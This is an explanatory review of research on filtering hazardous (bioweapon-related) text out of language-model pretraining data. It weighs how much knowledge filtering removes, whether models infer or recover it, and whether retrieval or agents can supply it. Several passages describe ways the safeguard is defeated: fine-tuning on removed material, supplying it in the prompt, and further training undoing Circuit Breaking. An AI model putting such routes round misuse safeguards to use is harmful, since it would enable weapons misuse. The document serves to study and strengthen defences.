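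The filtered models might also have scored badly because the filter had removed multiple-choice questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check, the researchers trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, which they had screened with the word list. The documents came from the training part of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the difference.

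The researchers also tried showing the filtered models 16 solved questions first and, separately, adding a prefix optimised to draw out correct answers. They report that neither method brought out much knowledge, and that both were least effective on the cloze test.

A failed side experiment gave another reason to distrust the scores. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with false technical content, hoping that training on the altered papers would further reduce the filtered model's knowledge. Instead, the false papers often raised its scores. False biology cannot teach correct answers, so the team suspect that it made the model familiar enough with biological language to use clues in the test.

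The cloze result is the strongest evidence that the knowledge is gone, but a chance-level score does not prove that none remains. The cloze test is hard even for models that have learned the subject, partly because a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the benchmark's wording of it. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, scored 52.4% on the robust subset, nine points above the *Deep Ignorance* baseline, but both scored about 36% on the cloze test. The cloze test did not detect that difference, so it could also fail to detect a little knowledge remaining in a filtered model.

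### Anthropic's one-third reduction

Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions to compare models trained with and without Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text. They describe the model size only as "medium".

Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model was 5.8 points above. Anthropic reports a 33% reduction, which is the 2.9-point drop divided by the original 8.7 points. Neither model was far above guessing, so the 33% figure doesn't mean that a well-informed model lost a third of its knowledge.

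By a simple estimate, there was little knowledge to remove. If a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses at random on the rest, a score of 33.7% means it knows about 12% of the answers, and a score of 30.8% means it knows about 8%. Always choosing the longest answer would score higher than both models on the biology questions.

The drop is probably real, since Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 points on each accuracy. Its size is less certain, because small errors matter more when the baseline's lead is small. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The researchers also tried several thresholds and reported this figure for one that left harmless abilities intact. Selecting a result this way often slightly overstates the effect, so a repeat at the same threshold might find a smaller one.

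It is hard to predict from this how the filter would affect a model with much more knowledge. The facts a weak model learns are probably the most common ones, which appear in textbooks and news stories as well as specialist papers, so a filter may miss some of their sources. A stronger model would also learn rarer facts from a few specialist documents, and a filter might remove all of those documents, which could make the reduction larger. But a stronger model also learns more from each document the filter misses, which would make the reduction smaller.

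Anthropic's results look closer to those of *Deep Ignorance* when measured in the same way. On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% and 46% of the baseline's lead, compared with Anthropic's 33%. Much of the apparent contrast between "a third" and "nearly everything" arises because *Deep Ignorance* also used stricter tests. Differences in the filters, Anthropic's broader range of subjects and its weaker baseline could account for the rest.

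### Measuring ignorance in computing power

Rathi and Radford compared models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Most were too weak for question tests, so the researchers measured each model's loss on medical text, which shows how well it predicts that text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when it assigns a low probability to the actual one. A model that gives "artery" a high probability after "coronary" has a lower loss on that word than one that gives every noun the same probability.

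They collected medical papers for the target domain, biology papers for the adjacent domain, and papers on subjects such as physics and philosophy for everything else. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove papers that were in the wrong group, and their own labelling method to exclude individual off-topic tokens.

A difference in loss is hard to interpret on its own, so Rathi and Radford converted it into a difference in training compute. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted medical loss against training compute. For each filtered model, they used this curve to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The effective compute slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that smaller amount.

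In an invented example, the unfiltered model's loss falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, while the filtered model's loss falls by about 5%.

| Computing used in training | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Computing an unfiltered model needs for the filtered loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.22 | 0.3 | 3 times |
| 10 | 3.60 | 4.00 | 1 | 10 times |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.79 | 3.2 | 32 times |
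| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3.60 | 10 | 100 times |

In the last row, the filtered model uses 1,000 units of compute to reach a loss of 3.60. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 100-fold.

For the largest models in the real experiment, which had 1.8 billion parameters, removing the flagged tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text, compared with about 30 times for document filtering.

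The figure of 7,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Rathi and Radford trained their models in the usual compute-optimal way, increasing the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of that number. An unfiltered model with one 7,000th of the compute would therefore have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the measured points. The document-filtering figure corresponds to a model of about 330 million parameters, well within the range they tested.

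Loss on medical text reflects vocabulary as well as understanding. A model trained with token removal never learns to produce the flagged words, so it would assign them a low probability even where predicting them required little medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss masking has a built-in advantage on this measure because it acts directly on the loss. They tested their largest models on medical questions for this reason.

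### Answers to medical questions

Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on 122,000 practice questions from general subjects, such as reading comprehension and school science, before giving them multiple-choice tests. The tests were the medical parts of MMLU and two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the United States licensing exam.

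Both token-filtered and document-filtered models scored around chance on the two sets of exam questions, though the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the licensing questions and the medical parts of MMLU. Results were similar when the models rated each answer without being shown the alternatives. The gap between the two kinds of filter was therefore much smaller on questions than the 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns might suggest. This is partly because scores cannot fall much below chance, so two models can both score near chance even if one predicts medical text far better.

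To test open-ended answers, the researchers trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. The paper gives two different summaries of the result. According to the main text, the token-filtered models' answers were four times less relevant and coherent than the baseline's and ten times less correct. According to a figure caption, they were three times less relevant and coherent and up to twenty times less correct. In both summaries, correctness fell the most, and document filtering had a smaller effect than token filtering.

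Sample answers illustrate these ratios. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the baseline model correctly described food contaminated with a toxin-producing bacterium. The document-filtered model also described contaminated food but named the wrong germs, such as salmonella. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media, and the one trained with token removal described it as a problem of cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models described low temperatures.

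These answers suggest that document filtering left some general medical knowledge in place, as expected from a filter that misses medical passages in the documents it keeps. They also show why a free-response test is useful, since a document-filtered model that scores at chance on a licensing exam can still state that botulism comes from food, a fact too basic for the exam to test.

Five sample questions are weak evidence on their own, and a language model's ratings measure correctness only roughly. But the ratings are consistent with the exam results and the loss, and errors in one of these measures are unlikely to explain the results of the other two.

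### Starting late and missing some of the text

Both experiments with published sizes applied their filters throughout pretraining. A developer might prefer to filter only the last part, when there is less text to process and mistakes are easier to correct. Rathi and Radford tested this with models of up to 521 million parameters by varying when loss masking began. Waiting until 40% of training had passed made the filter about ten times less effective, measured by the slowdown, and filtering the remaining 60% did not undo what the model had already learned.

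The same team measured the effect of filter errors by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens were labeled harmless and some harmless tokens were labeled medical. Even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the error rate was high.

This result matters for hazardous subjects, where filters may be less accurate than those for medicine because examples are scarce. However, random flips only roughly imitate real errors. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole topic or style of writing, which would leave the model with a coherent body of knowledge instead of scattered fragments.

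### Does filtering work better on larger models?

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filter because the unfiltered models improved faster on medical text as they grew. The slowdown in the invented table above rises from 3 to 100 for the same reason.

The pattern follows from how fast the two losses fall. Suppose the unfiltered loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−α), where *C* is the computing used in training, and the filtered loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−β). Setting the two losses equal shows that the slowdown grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − β/α). Rathi and Radford found that β was smaller than α on medical text, so the slowdown kept growing. It would stay constant if β equaled α. If β were half of α, as in the table, a hundredfold increase in computing would multiply the slowdown by ten.

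Larger filtered models still get better at predicting the target text, though more slowly than unfiltered models do. In the table, the filtered model's loss falls from 4.22 to 3.60 even as its slowdown rises from 3 to 100. For misuse risk, the filtered model's absolute ability matters more than its distance from a baseline that nobody has released. A filter could look increasingly effective when measured by slowdown while the filtered model slowly approached a dangerous level of knowledge.

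The evidence for the trend is also narrow, because it comes only from loss. Rathi and Radford gave the question tests only to their largest models, so there are no exam scores or free answers from smaller models to show whether knowledge follows the same curve.

O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering can still work in a considerably larger model. By the standard estimate, which multiplies parameters by training tokens, each of their runs used nearly 60 times as much computing as Rathi and Radford's largest. Their models were also trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the medical experiment, so they had more opportunity to learn from anything the filter missed. But they trained only one size of model, on a different subject and with different tests, so their result cannot extend the curve. They list scaling trends as a question for future work.

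Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few documents a filter misses. They suggest extending the measurements beyond 7 billion parameters, but the reversal could begin at any size, and a smooth curve among small models would not help predict it.

The number of missed documents also tends to grow with the model, because developers train larger models on more text. A filter that misses 2% of the target documents leaves 200 of them in a corpus that contains 10,000, and 20,000 in a corpus that contains a million. A model trained on the second corpus has a hundred times as much target text to learn from and, if it is also larger, needs less of it to learn the same facts. A developer who moved from a small model to a large one might therefore need higher recall to keep the large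 model from learning more of the targeted knowledge than the small one did.

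## Can a model work out removed knowledge from what is left?

A filtered model can recover some of the removed knowledge from documents the filter missed, from fragments inside documents it rightly kept, and by inference from related subjects. The public evidence comes from small models or from harmless subjects such as medicine, chess and geography. This evidence suggests that a little missed text can restore a surprising amount of ability, and that models infer general rules much more readily than arbitrary details.

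### Documents the filter missed

To test how mistakes weaken a filter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped labels from their best token classifier, which already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its labels raises that figure to about 19%, because a few flips correct a mistake but most create one. As the error rate rose, the compute slowdown fell, following a power law. If the same curve continues below 11%, more accurate labels would make the filter considerably stronger, but this is extrapolation because the experiment could only add errors.

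Rathi and Radford propose compensating for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes more text. This relies on large models learning the harmless subjects from the text that remains. In their tests, more aggressive filters gave a better trade-off between lost medical ability and preserved ability as the models grew. But they ran these tests with their best classifier, so they did not show directly that a lower threshold can compensate for a poor one. And if a large model can learn biology from the few biology passages left in its data, it can presumably also learn medicine from the few medical passages the filter missed.

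Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, controlled exactly how much text the filter missed. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They had machine-translated the Spanish versions themselves, so they knew the correct label for every story and could let a chosen percentage through the filter. The model became much better at predicting Spanish when even a few Spanish stories got through. A language may be unusually easy to learn this way because every sentence gives practice in the same grammar and common words, whereas a laboratory technique might appear in only one of the missed documents.

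*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) gives a formula for how ability depends on the share of target text that remains. The main experiments used models trained on chess games, with each move as one token. When a player's king is under attack, or "in check", the rules require a move that ends the attack. The researchers withheld this skill with a form of loss masking. The model read every move of every game, but they trained it to predict only a fraction *f* of the moves made in reply to check.

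They measured the skill as odds, meaning the probability the model gives to legal replies divided by the probability it gives to moves that leave the king under attack. They then compared models that predicted the rest of the game equally well, and found that

odds with fraction *f* = *f* × (odds with all replies) + (1 − *f*) × (odds with none).

The last term is what the model learns from the rest of its training data. For models that still predicted games poorly, training on no replies gave odds about 13% as large as training on all of them. For models that predicted games well, it gave odds about 1.5% as large. The table applies the formula to both cases. Its last column assumes that a strong model trained on every reply has odds of 50 to 1.

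| Replies to check left in training | Weak model's odds, compared with full training | Strong model's odds, compared with full training | Strong model's probability of a legal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.5% | 42% |
| 1% | 14% | 2.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% | 85% |
| 30% | 39% | 31% | 94% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Leaving 1% of the replies in the data hardly affects the weak model, because it learns far more from the rest of the game. In the strong model, the same 1% raises the odds by two-thirds, and leaving 10% raises them nearly eightfold. A filter therefore needs higher recall to have the same relative effect on a better model, even if the corpus stays the same size.

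The formula closely matched measurements from chess models with 9.7 million and 64 million parameters. It also worked fairly well for models with 7 billion parameters that had seen 30% of the usual statements about countries' capitals. It was less accurate for skills in other domains, such as the board game Othello, until the researchers fitted it to each skill separately.

The formula uses proportions, so it does not give the number of documents needed to teach a model a single fact. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that small absolute amounts of malicious text can influence a model's behaviour even as models and datasets grow. But attackers write such text to have as much effect as possible. Scientific papers that a filter misses are not written this way, and teaching a fact may take more of them, or fewer if the fact is simple.

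Text in other languages is a likely source of missed documents. O'Brien and colleagues' English-only classifier had no examples of hazardous papers in Chinese or Russian, though their word list might catch some through Latin species names. The Spanish experiment does not show how much a model would learn from the papers that were missed, because its target was the language itself, whereas the question for a weapons filter is whether facts read in one language help the model answer in another.

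### Fragments in harmless documents

GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases quoted in English pages, and Rathi and Radford add that researchers could bring it out with suitable text in the prompt. A test without such a prompt might have missed it, and tests of filtered models could likewise miss other knowledge learned from fragments.

Rathi and Radford also cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much individual training tokens influenced a model's output. The influence varied substantially between tokens in the same document, so a few words in an otherwise irrelevant page may matter more than the page's topic suggests. However, an influential token might affect the model's style or its choice of subject without teaching it anything dangerous.

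Document filters have an arithmetic problem when target material is scattered across most of the corpus. Suppose that a share *p* of documents contain target material, that the filter removes a share *R* of those documents, and that the developer refills the corpus with filtered text from the same source. Compared with an unfiltered corpus, the share of target material left is

(1 − *R*) / (1 − *pR*).

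If the target is rare, *p* is close to zero and a filter with 90% recall leaves about 10% of the target material. In Marosi and Antal's chess data, however, about 94% of games contain a check. A filter that caught 90% of those games would still leave checks at 66% of their original density. Games without a check are so rare that the missed games make up most of what remains, and most of the games added to replace those removed.

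Rathi and Radford found some medical tokens in about 77% of their documents. By the same formula, a filter that caught 90% of those documents would discard nearly 70% of the corpus and leave medical text at a third of its original density. This assumes that the documents the filter missed contain as much medical text as the ones it caught, which is pessimistic because a filter is more likely to miss a document with only a passing mention.

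### Facts that no document states

A model might also learn a fact that appears nowhere in its training data, by combining hints from many documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Connecting the Dots*, and they chose the question because it matters for filtering. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and directions between well-known cities and hidden cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that no single distance would identify it, and the researchers added noise so that the model could not match distances it had memorised.

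After training the model on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, the researchers asked it what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model gave the correct answers for Paris more often when asked about City 50337 than when asked about other labels. Its prompt contained none of the distances, and it did not write out any reasoning. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips, and the definition of a mathematical function from input-output pairs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both.

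The ability was also unreliable in these experiments. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and smaller models had trouble with complex patterns. These results are weak evidence about today's models, because the experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old.

Two differences from filtering also made the experiment's task easier. The training data consisted of thousands of similar statements about five hidden places, whereas hints about a removed fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The model also already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, but a filter tries to remove the underlying knowledge. The function task is closer to filtering because the model had to describe a rule that no example stated, though the rules were as simple as adding 14 to a number.

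Marosi and Antal tested whether models could work out a skill they had never learned. They trained chess models from scratch on games without any checks, then showed them the first check in each of 2,000 other games. The legal reply that the models ranked highest matched the human player's move in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

The researchers used pairs of positions to test whether the models had learned only which moves are common. They compared the same two moves in both positions, one legal only in the first and the other only in the second. A model that ignored the board would always prefer the same move, so it would get no pair entirely right. The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, did so in 78%. Models trained on ordinary games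 did so in 93% to 97%. The models under test had therefore inferred much of the rule, and the largest had inferred more of it than the smallest.

One chess model had read replies to check but had not been trained to predict them. It put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. It could rank legal replies well, but it often failed to limit its choice to them. A person who knew the rules could list the legal moves, ask the model to choose, and get advice almost as good as the fully trained model's. Similarly, a filtered model's partial knowledge could be more useful to someone who already knows part of the subject.

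The models could infer this much because ordinary chess involves related rules. Even when they are not in check, players may not move their king onto an attacked square or expose it by moving a piece that shields it. When the researchers also withheld training on positions where such a mistake was possible, the contribution from the rest of the data fell by 63%. Removing other positions at random reduced it by 19% or 33%. This suggests that developers who want to prevent inference may also need to remove part of the adjacent domain.

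However, teaching a model some of the removed knowledge doesn't always help it work out related parts. In chess, a player can block some checks by placing a piece between the king and the attacker, but not a check from a knight. The researchers took a model trained on games without checks and trained it further on 3,072 replies to knight checks. Its probability of making a legal reply rose from 57% to 90% for other knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

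In the same study, a model clearly failed to infer a rule of chemical notation. SMILES is a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text, and it marks a ring of atoms by putting the same digit at the two points where the ring joins. The model read closing digits throughout training but was not trained to predict them. Where a ring should close, it gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004 and usually continued with another atom. Matching digits are a convention, so a model cannot deduce them from the rest of the notation as it can deduce much about check from the rest of chess.

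Inference is harder to separate from leakage with web text. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text after removing 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that predicted other text equally well. When asked to complete Rust functions, it produced code that compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Some of this ability must have come from the remaining 3% of documents. Some may have come from similar programming languages, but the experiment cannot show how much.

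The experiment on capitals has a similar weakness. The 7-billion-parameter models with 30% of the usual training did better than that 30% alone would predict, so the rest of the corpus seems to have helped. But the researchers withheld a capital's name only where it appeared within 128 tokens after the country's name, so the rule would have missed sentences that named the capital first. The models may have read the answer in those sentences rather than inferred it.

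### A test with viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues studied transfer between related subjects in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn to fill in letters that the researchers have hidden. Unlike ordinary language models, they cannot answer a question or explain a procedure.

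The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 49.5 million protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data). A wider one removed those from families that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus (0.26%), and the next removed those from all viruses (0.88%). The widest filter also removed other proteins that closely resembled viral ones (4.77% in total). The researchers tested how well the models filled in hidden letters in the sequences, predicted the effects of mutations and identified which parts of a folded protein touch.

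Filtering mostly reduced performance on one viral family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the ability to fill in hidden letters that the largest model lost when trained without viral proteins. The researchers also compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings agree completely. Filtering lowered the correlation by 0.34 for retroviruses, but by less than 0.02 for the family that includes influenza and for a family of viruses that infect bacteria.

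Maiwald and colleagues point to how well their models did without the filter as an explanation for this pattern. The unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, and the better they did on a family, the more performance tended to drop with filtering. In the other families, the filter could remove little ability because the models had never learned them well. This explanation is simpler than supposing that proteins from other organisms made up for the missing data in every family except retroviruses.

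Other results are better evidence that related data can partly replace what the filter removed. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. In models trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). These models must have improved by learning from non-viral proteins.

The researchers also fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral proteins unrelated to the fine-tuning data, it closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

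The amount of transfer also seems to depend on what the model had to predict. In the two largest models, filtering did less harm to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein would stay stable than to predictions of how well it would function. This may be because stability depends on the same physics in every protein, while a viral protein's function depends on the virus and its host.

But the models learned little about one viral family from data on the others. In models with 650 million parameters, removing some families had little effect on predictions for the families that remained. Those predictions should have become noticeably worse if the models had learned much about each family from the others. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the models mostly needed data from a family to make good predictions for it, and fine-tuning on the removed sequences did restore nearly all of the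 lost performance. They trained each model only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

### Could a capable model rederive everything?

Some critics of filtering argue that a sufficiently capable model could work out how to make a weapon without training on any text about weapons. People invented every existing weapon using more general science, so a model that understood the science could do the same. A user could describe the effect they wanted without naming a weapon, and the model could reason its way to a method. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove most of chemistry and physics or weaken the model's reasoning. Either would ruin the model for ordinary work, because solving legitimate problems takes the same reasoning as reconstructing a dangerous method.

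The experiments above give this argument only limited support. The chess models only partly inferred a rule that the remaining games illustrated constantly, and the SMILES model did not infer an arbitrary convention at all. Practical knowledge is often more like the convention than the rule, because theory may explain why a procedure works without revealing how long a step takes, which of several similar materials to use, or why the result keeps failing. People usually learn these things by trial and error and write them down in the documents a filter is meant to remove. The original inventors had laboratories and years of failed attempts as well as theory.

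A filter that removed only such details could therefore be valuable even if the model could work out every principle. However, an Anthropic employee has reported that narrow filters had small effects on the company's models. This could be because the models inferred what was removed, because the filters missed some documents, or because the same details also appear in ordinary scientific papers.

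The evidence that models cannot work out removed knowledge is also limited. Marosi and Antal's models chose each move immediately, and Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models reason in writing. Current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they might combine general facts in ways that neither experiment could detect. A model could also suggest experiments for the user to carry out, or use a search tool to look up details it cannot infer.

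If a filtered model needs long reasoning to reach an answer, misuse may be easier to detect. Rathi and Radford note that a monitoring classifier would have more text about the dangerous subject to examine. This would help a developer who runs the model and the classifier, but not one who has released the parameters.

A decisive experiment would need a harmless subject that rests on general science but depends on trial and error, such as pottery glazing. Researchers would remove it from the training data of models of several sizes, up to the largest they could afford. In some versions they would put back 10, 100 or 1,000 of the removed documents to measure the effect of missed text. In others they would scatter single sentences about glazing through unrelated pages, or remove the most closely related chemistry as well. Before filtering, they would add invented facts to the glazing documents.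 A model could not infer these facts from other text, so if a filtered model reproduced them, its training data must have included text the filter missed.

They would then ask each model about the principles of glazing and about practical details that potters had checked, without search tools and with different amounts of reasoning. If the filtered models approached the unfiltered ones on practical details as they grew larger and reasoned for longer, but still didn't know the invented facts, that would be strong evidence that capable models can rederive what a filter removes. If they caught up only on the principles, developers would have good reason to expect filtering to withhold practical details even from models that reason well.

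## What if the missing information is supplied at the time of use?

A filtered model that can't work out a practical detail may still be able to read it in its context. A language model answers questions using its parameters, which hold what it learned in training, and its context, which is the text it is given. The context includes the user's question, any attached documents and any search results. Reading this text doesn't change the parameters, so someone has to supply the information again in the next conversation.

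Filtering affects only the model's parameters. A model learns reading skills from all its training data, so one trained without virology papers can still use a repair manual to find the cause of a fault. It can use the same skills on a virology paper it is given.

The user doesn't have to find the paper, either. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents or the web for passages that match the question and copies the best ones into the model's context. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action such as a search, reading the result and then choosing the next action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online retrieval.

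### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues measured how well their 6.9-billion-parameter models could use supplied text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the papers that defined their target domain. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested each model twice, once with the abstracts ("open-book") and once without ("closed-book").

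The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and slightly below the unfiltered baseline with them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best answers may combine what a model has just read with what it already knows. For example, an abstract might use a technical term without defining it, and only the baseline would have seen the term before.

This was an easy reading test because each question came with exactly the right abstract and no irrelevant or contradictory text. The team compare this to using a search tool that never makes a mistake. A good score means that a filtered model can find a stated fact in a short passage, but not necessarily that it can follow a long procedure, reconcile two papers that disagree or explain why an experiment failed.

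Models with Circuit Breaking did badly even when the abstract contained the answer. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal processing of text about the harmful target domain, so it can interfere with reading as well as recall. Adding it to a filtered model therefore addressed a weakness of filtering, which does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt.

However, no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including filtering combined with Circuit Breaking, withstood both supplied text and further training at once. The training probably undid Circuit Breaking, which the team had found fragile in other tests, and so restored the model's ability to read about the subject. Filtering had never limited that ability. Casper and colleagues describe safeguards that resist both tampering and supplied information as an unsolved problem.

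### Does someone who has the document need the model?

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that this weakness might not matter much. An attacker who can connect a model to a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model probably offers little "uplift", meaning help beyond what the person could get from other sources. On this view, the filtered model in the open-book test repeated what its user could already have read.

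That is true of the open-book test almost by design, because the questions were supposed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It is less convincing for harder tasks. A person may have the right papers but not understand them, or understand each paper but not see how to combine them. A model can translate a paper, explain its terms, do the calculations and adapt a method to different equipment, and filtering is meant to leave these general skills intact.

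By autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining and filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, had come to believe that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can train a model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. The paper had reported both problems, but O'Brien thinks it was too optimistic because it concentrated on what filtering could achieve. In his view, it should have stressed that keeping a model from learning something is not enough when anyone can modify the model.

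O'Brien says the footnote was based on the chatbots of summer 2025, which didn't obviously help an attacker who already had a search tool or the relevant data. Agents now add much more. He knows how to program, but he still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock, so having the knowledge doesn't make a model redundant.

His experience is a good counterexample to the footnote, but it doesn't show how useful a filtered agent would be. O'Brien's agents are presumably built on models that learned programming from large amounts of code. A filtered agent would be more like one that had never seen code and had to learn programming from manuals while it worked. Programming also gives unusually fast feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message within seconds, while a failed laboratory experiment may take days and leave no clear sign of what went wrong.

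O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about the target domain when text about it is in the model's context. He thinks this will take new science rather than more of the existing techniques. The Anthropic employee who reported small effects from narrow filters also expects filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Both forecasts come from people with relevant experience, but neither is supported by measurements of filtered agents.

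Another objection is that even a perfect filter would be redundant. An agent could still look up the dangerous material, so the developer would need to monitor the agent or train it not to help. If those measures worked, the objection goes, the developer wouldn't need the filter.

This assumes that the other measures work nearly every time. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful request in 20. An unfiltered model can answer the missed request from its parameters. A filtered model has to get the right document first, so the monitor has two more chances to catch the misuse, in the search and in the document. Filtering could therefore reduce the number of successful attempts without preventing them all.

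Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the monitor, so the filter only makes them find the missing text themselves. This may take minutes if one public paper contains everything they need, and it takes longer if the knowledge is scattered across hundreds of documents that an unfiltered model would have absorbed during training. But much of what a filter removes came from the internet, where an attacker can find it too.

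### How much background knowledge does an agent need?

Much of this dispute depends on whether an agent that knows nothing about a subject can find and use documents as well as one that already knows it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. They wrote in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, from March 2026, that they knew of no direct test of this in large models, and no public test seems to have appeared since.

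A lack of knowledge could hold an agent back at several points. Suppose a potter asks why a glaze has pulled away from a bowl and left bare patches. An agent that knows ceramics would search for "crawling", the potters' word for this fault, but one that doesn't would have to describe the patches in its search and learn the word from the results. It might also struggle to tell sound advice from a hobbyist's guess, or fail to notice that a recipe omits a step potters take for granted.

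The agent could make up for some of this ignorance by first reading an introduction to ceramics, but that takes time and uses up some of the limited amount of text it can keep in view. The handicap should therefore shrink as agents become able to work for longer and keep more text in view.

Research on retrieval offers only indirect evidence. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu et al., 2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of text, then gave them five retrieved passages with each test question. On multiple-choice tests, the passages raised accuracy more in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Background knowledge may have helped these models use the passages, but more pretraining also improves reading comprehension in general. A filtered model trains for as long as its unfiltered baseline and lacks only one subject, so these results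 can't predict how much trouble it would have using passages on that subject.

*RARE* (2026) found that retrieved text helped GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, most where the model knew least, which seems to suggest the opposite. Accuracy rose by 7 to 33 percentage points, depending on the subject. But a model that already scores 80% can gain at most 20 points, while one that scores 30% can gain up to 70. A model that knows less can therefore gain more from a document and still end up with the lower score, and for misuse the final level of ability matters more than the gain.

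Small models can also fail to use a document that contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models on general-knowledge questions, giving them a passage that included the correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without help. It often wrote something unrelated to the passage, and in about a quarter of its failures it declined to answer or hedged.

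These results seem to conflict with the open-book test, in which models of nearly the same size did well. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Pandey required the exact answer, and estimates that accepting wordy or partly matching answers would raise the score to about 21%. He also used a compressed version of the model, and chose passages that contained the words of the answer but may not have explained it. O'Brien and colleagues' models only had to choose between options, using the abstract from which the question was written. The open-book test may therefore overstate how well a small model can use a document to write its own answer. Neither experiment is strong evidence about today's largest models, which are far better at understanding text.

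Finding the right document is also difficult. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether search agents can find papers that could inspire new research. About half of the relevant papers never appeared in an agent's search results. Of those that did, about two-thirds appeared in the first search, and later searches added few. Agents also discarded relevant papers after finding them. In one case, two relevant papers ranked first and fifth in the search results, but one agent kept only one of them and another kept neither.

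Ordinary agents therefore fall well short of the perfect search that the open-book test assumes. But a paper that might inspire new research is a vaguer target than a particular fact, so the same agents might do much better at looking up a missing detail. *ScholarCatalyst* also didn't compare agents with different amounts of background knowledge.

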